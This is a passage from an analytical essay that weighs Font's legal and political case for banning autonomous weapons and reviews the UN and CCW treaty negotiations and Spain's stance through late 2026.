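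Soldiers also find it difficult to tell civilians from combatants. Alcalde and Aguiar cite an estimate that about 32% of the people killed by human-operated drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2010 were civilians. A fair comparison would measure the machine against soldiers as they actually perform, often tired and watching a screen thousands of kilometres from the target. Nobody can make that comparison from the evidence in Ukraine. Recognising a propane tank is also much easier than judging whether an armed man is a shepherd.

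Another objection is that some targets do not require such judgements. A weapon might attack only radar stations in a desert or warships far from shipping lanes, where a commander has good reason to believe there are no civilians. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, replies in his prologue to *Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autónomas* by Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez (2018) that those who defend limited uses, like those who expect full compliance in the future, are talking about a technology that nobody knows how to build.

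His reply is convincing against the promise of a robot that can recognise a Taliban fighter, but less so when the target is a radar. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to home in on radar signals since the 1990s. By Font's definition the Harpy is automated, because it follows fixed rules, but a learned model could do the same job. The case is less certain at sea, where fishing boats and hospital ships also sail.

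When a weapon targets people, the absence of civilians does not solve every problem. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, called the drones in the Chasiv Yar test "fully indiscriminate" in France 24's *'Civilians will be put in harm's way' expert warns* (2026), because they would not tell a combatant from a child. Even if only soldiers were in the area, a drone set to destroy everything would attack those who were wounded or had surrendered. Font's premise is therefore convincing for weapons that target people but much weaker for those that attack only military equipment.

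### How many deaths are too many

Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage sought. Font argues that no calculation can settle whether an attack is proportionate, because the assessment depends on common sense and good faith, and people disagree about how many civilian deaths are "excessive". Following the legal scholar Markus Wagner, she concludes that the answer depends on the assessor's values, and she doubts that an algorithm could ever make this judgment.

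But if proportionality were this subjective, it would also be hard to say that a human commander had broken the rule. Font gave a more workable standard in 2014. She wrote that one should judge an attack by whether the person who ordered it was reasonably well informed and made reasonable use of the information available. A court can apply this test without agreeing on how many deaths are acceptable.

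An autonomous weapon might not have to judge proportionality itself. A soldier makes that judgement before firing a rifle, and a commander could likewise weigh the expected harm before launching an autonomous weapon. The commander could also limit where it operates, for how long and what kinds of target it can attack.

Font gives her best answer earlier in her article. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will attack, or where and when. The longer it operates and the larger the area, the less reliable the commander's original assessment becomes, since a bus may arrive or a family may return home. Little can change before a drone attacks a known radar within ten minutes, but so much can change while one searches a town for several hours that nobody has really judged the attack it finally makes.

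### From the three principles to illegality

Font's premises do not fully support her conclusion. She relies on the rule against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, chiefly those that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. A weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets may break that rule. But a weapon is not indiscriminate just because it is hard to find someone to punish for its use, and proportionality is a rule about particular attacks rather than types of weapon. Her premises support the narrower conclusion that existing law already forbids many uses of autonomous weapons, especially against people in places where civilians live. A ban on all autonomous weapons would need a new treaty, which she also asks for.

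Under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, states must check whether a new weapon would break international law. Sharkey doubts that these reviews could guarantee compliance for autonomous weapons, even if the weapons are not considered indiscriminate, because they are less predictable than other weapons. He cites a US Defense Department list of possible failures that includes coding errors, cyberattacks, jamming and enemy decoys. An enemy could learn to deceive a weapon that had passed every test.

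### Fear, anger and compassion

Defenders of autonomous weapons say that machines could obey the law better than soldiers, who act out of fear, anger and a desire for revenge. A robot, they argue, has none of these feelings, processes more information faster, and does not need to protect itself. Font accepts much of this. She agrees that robots would not rape, torture or deliberately harm civilians unless someone programmed them to.

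She replies that some emotions protect people, because it is easier to kill without compassion, pity or empathy. She imagines a child holding a weapon. An autonomous weapon might shoot, and that might be legal because the child is armed. A soldier might think of his own child and look for another solution, such as capturing the armed child.

The example is persuasive, but the machine in it obeys the law, and the soldier does better than the law requires. It therefore suggests that obeying the law is not enough, not that machines cannot obey it, which is her legal argument. A frightened soldier facing a gun might also fire at once, whereas an army could instruct a robot, which has no life to lose, to wait until the child shoots. That instruction would work only if the robot could recognise the child, which is again the problem of distinction.

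Neither side offers figures on whether compassion prevents more killings in war than fear and anger cause. Font has a stronger point when she doubts that a machine could tell a lawful order from an unlawful one. Soldiers can refuse to take part in a massacre, and a commander who plans one has to take that into account. A machine built to carry out its mission would remove this obstacle, even if it never made a recognition error.

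In the same discussion she writes that humans are fallible and "these machines are not". This contradicts the rest of her article, where she starts by saying that learned systems always carry some error and concludes that the probability of error is significant. She links human fallibility to guilt, so she may mean that a machine cannot do wrong morally, or that it carries out its mission without hesitating. Read literally, the sentence fits the programmed robots of her 2014 essay better than the neural networks of 2024. Her opponents could also use the claim, since a weapon that never failed would be easier to defend than the unreliable one she describes.

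## Easier wars and the case for a ban

Font's political argument against autonomous weapons would still apply if engineers built one that obeyed the laws of war. In her 2024 article, she argues that these weapons will make wars easier to start. Politicians hesitate to go to war partly because voters turn against them when soldiers are killed. If machines do the fighting, leaders face less of this pressure, so they put less effort into non-violent solutions and can keep a long war going without the public tiring of it. She says politicians increasingly ask for operations with "zero deaths" among their own troops and promote the new weapons for that reason. Drones also cost much less than fighter aircraft. She calls the result low-cost war, in ethical and political terms as well as economic ones.

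### Do casualties restrain governments?

Research on public opinion partly supports her. In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), the US political scientist John Mueller compared polls from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Support for the wars fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold. The first few thousand losses therefore reduced support as much as tens of thousands did later, which fits Font's view that leaders fear even small losses.

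Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler (2006) found in *Success Matters* that Americans tolerated casualties in the Iraq war much better when they expected to win. Both studies concern the United States. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine for almost five years despite enormous losses, so casualties seem to restrain a government much less when it controls the press and punishes protest.

It is harder to show that drones have made the use of force more frequent. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 563 US strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen during Barack Obama's presidency, most of them by drones, and 57 under George W. Bush. The United States had many more drones by then, but nobody knows what Obama would have done without them. He might have sent piloted aircraft or special forces, or left some of the targets alone.

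The 2011 intervention in Libya is better evidence. US law limits how long a president can keep forces in hostilities without Congress's approval. The Obama administration said the limit did not apply, partly because there were no US ground troops and little risk of US casualties. Piloted aircraft did most of the bombing, but the administration still used the low risk to soldiers as an argument for avoiding a vote, which is the reasoning that worries Font.

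The philosopher Peter Asaro, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, said in an October 2023 interview (La Marea's *Peter Asaro*) that governments are more willing to attack populated areas when they believe their weapons are precise. They then carry out more attacks, which may kill more civilians in total. He gave no figures, but his reasoning supports Font's point that saving soldiers does not necessarily save civilians.

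Many governments share the concern. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a UN resolution that lists "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts" among the risks, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Font says little about countries that are attacked. Ukraine did not choose its war, and cheap drones have helped it resist a larger army. Weapons that make defence easier could also discourage an attacker, so the overall effect on the number of wars is uncertain.

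### Distance and responsibility

Font also argues, following the American writer P. W. Singer, that physical distance weakens a soldier's sense of responsibility. Soldiers can now fight in shifts and go home to dinner and their children's homework. But this describes the pilot of a remotely controlled drone, whereas an autonomous weapon, by her own definition, has no human supervisor.

Drone pilots don't seem indifferent to their work. Otto and Webber (2013) found in *Mental health diagnoses and counseling among pilots of remotely piloted aircraft in the United States Air Force* that these pilots had mental health problems at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for differences such as age. A drone pilot may watch someone for hours before killing them, and then see the result. Nobody has to watch what an autonomous weapon does, so the argument about distance is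 stronger against the weapons Font wants to ban than against the drones she describes.

Font's argument about casualties also applies to remotely piloted drones, which keep soldiers out of danger just as well as autonomous ones do. She told Xarxanet that no one was asking for a ban on armed drones, only for a human to decide whether to fire. If fewer dead soldiers make war easier, a ban on autonomous weapons alone would leave much of the problem in place.

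Font only briefly mentions what autonomy adds, writing that the new weapons allow more military action with fewer soldiers. Remotely piloted drones need trained operators and a radio link that the enemy can jam. A government with weapons that needed neither could attack on a much larger scale while risking hardly anyone on its own side.

### Whose lives count

Font asks whether soldiers' lives are worth more than civilians' if the technology spares soldiers while civilians go on dying. She accuses societies of a double standard because they demand military interventions but will not accept sacrifices of their own.

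One reply is that governments have a duty to protect the people they send to war. In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that it is wrong to order soldiers to take deadly risks for no purpose, so the army ought to use a remotely controlled aircraft if it can carry out a just mission equally well. This is convincing when civilians are in no greater danger, since the soldier's risk has not been shifted to them. But a remotely piloted aircraft already fulfils this duty, so the duty alone is no reason to remove the human decision.

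Font's accusation is more serious when protecting soldiers puts civilians at greater risk. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, writing about Israeli military ethics in 2005, gave a state's duty to its own soldiers priority over its duty to civilians outside its control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer, whose position is close to Font's, answered in 2009 that soldiers must accept some risk to spare civilians, whichever side the civilians belong to.

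### The ban and the campaign in Spain

Font ends her article by asking for a legally binding ban on both developing and using autonomous weapons. A ban on use alone would let armies stockpile them and decide in wartime whether to comply. But a ban on development would be hard to verify, since an inspector looking at a drone like the Harop could not tell which software it runs.

In Spain, the Centre Delàs takes this demand to universities, parliament and the government. Font told Xarxanet that governments follow opinion polls and the Spanish government has little reason to oppose these weapons if the public does not. She thinks most people are unaware of the problem and that young people's fascination with technology makes it harder to discuss.

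Some Spanish academics already take part in the debate. A human security chair linked to the law faculty of the Autonomous University of Barcelona attended the UN talks in Geneva in March 2026, according to UAB (2026).

Font expected little to change until some event caused a worldwide outcry. The drone attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, which Ukrainian investigators blamed on an autonomous weapon, could have caused one. But it did not persuade the main opponents of a treaty, who blocked negotiations four months later.

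### The nuclear-ban model

Font's international strategy is to win over countries that buy these weapons or do without them, and to use their majority at the United Nations. Her model is the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt although the nuclear powers stayed away. She puts her hope in "intermediate" countries, which are neither great powers nor among the poorest states.

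She told Xarxanet that Western states had not joined the nuclear treaty, but Austria, Ireland and New Zealand have. The coalition she hoped for also exists. In November 2026, those three countries led the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons with Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and Panama, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

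An obvious objection to a ban is that a treaty does not bind states that refuse to join, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty. Font herself warned in 2009 that companies could move cluster-bomb technology to countries outside the treaty banning those bombs. States can also leave a treaty when they feel threatened. Al-Monitor (2026) links recent European withdrawals from the landmine ban to fear of Russia.

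Autonomous weapons may be even harder to contain than nuclear ones, which only nine states have. The Russian drones in the Zaporizhzhia case carried computers that cost a few hundred dollars, so the number of countries making autonomous weapons could grow quickly.

Asaro answers that a treaty can still help by keeping most states from acquiring the weapons and preventing an international market from forming. That would also make it harder for armed groups to get them. The argument is reasonable for advanced systems that only a few companies sell, but less so for a cheap computer fitted to an ordinary drone.

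Font may also be too pessimistic about the countries that make weapons. She told Xarxanet that none of the industrialised countries developing these technologies favoured limits. But in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), 39 states declared themselves ready to negotiate, including the arms producers France, Germany, Italy and Sweden.

### Banning or regulating

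Instead of the complete ban that Font wants, those 39 states support a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others. The Red Cross, whose position Font cites, similarly proposes banning weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict and weapons that target people, and limiting the rest, for example by type of target, area and duration.

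Regulation could allow uses that put few civilians at risk, such as an attack on an isolated radar station, and more military powers might accept it. It could also cover the automated sentry guns that Font's definition leaves out. In *La inteligencia artificial aplicada a la robótica en los conflictos armados*, a review of the legal and military literature, Porcelli concludes that a preventive ban is not the solution. She notes that countries do not agree on what the concept covers.

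A ban is clearer than limits on area and duration, which depend on decisions that commanders make in secret during a war and that outsiders would struggle to check. Still, the two-tier approach fits Font's legal arguments better than her own proposal, because those arguments are strongest for weapons that target people. It does less to answer her political argument, since a drone that attacks only tanks also keeps the attacker's soldiers out of danger.

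Russia rejects both options. At a meeting in September 2026, its delegate said that existing humanitarian law applies in full and that he saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. He also argued that the weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Austria replied that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

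### The UN talks up to December 2026

In December 2023, 152 states voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, 4 voted against it and 11 abstained (Human Rights Watch, 2024). In November 2024, 161 states backed the next resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The number fell to 156 in 2025 and rose again in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions do not oblige any state to give up a weapon.

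The detailed talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, its expert group agreed on elements for a future instrument. They include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the removal of important paragraphs at the last minute.

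The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November to decide what to do with the text. During the week, 98 countries expressed support for a treaty, according to ABC Color's *Casi un centenar de países muestran su apoyo a un tratado* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the two countries weakened a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the draft no longer provided for a binding treaty, but Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

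The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it disappointing (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The campaign's view is easier to defend, because Russia and the United States can each still block a binding text. Løvold concludes that states wanting a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. Font favours going through the General Assembly, because a majority there can start negotiations without unanimous consent, as it did for the nuclear treaty.

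Font told Xarxanet that ten years of talks had produced only agreement on the need to reflect. States now also have an agreed description of the weapons and a drafting mandate, but they have accepted no new legal obligation, so her prediction of a very long path has been right so far.

Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after their talks mentions this agreement. Even if the agreement holds, it may fall short of Font's demand that a person decide whether to fire.

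### Spain's position

Spain was among the 39 states ready to negotiate in September 2025, so the Centre Delàs does not have to persuade its government that rules are needed. The remaining disagreement is over how much to prohibit and how hard to push for a treaty. Spain was not one of the seven countries leading the campaign for a quick treaty in November 2026.

Spain has also promoted voluntary rules. At a summit on military AI it hosted in 2026, 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for the use of force. The United States and China declined. Spain wanted to take the principles to the United Nations, according to Particle.news' *35 Nations Back Military AI Principles at REAIM Spain Summit*.

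Spain's response to the nuclear treaty shows the difficulty Font's campaign could face. Spain has still not joined, although a party that entered its coalition government in November 2023 had promised to promote ratification. Ban Monitor, which tracks support for the treaty, urges Spain to join. If most UN members adopted a ban on autonomous weapons without the United States, Spain would again have to choose between joining the ban and following its most powerful NATO ally.
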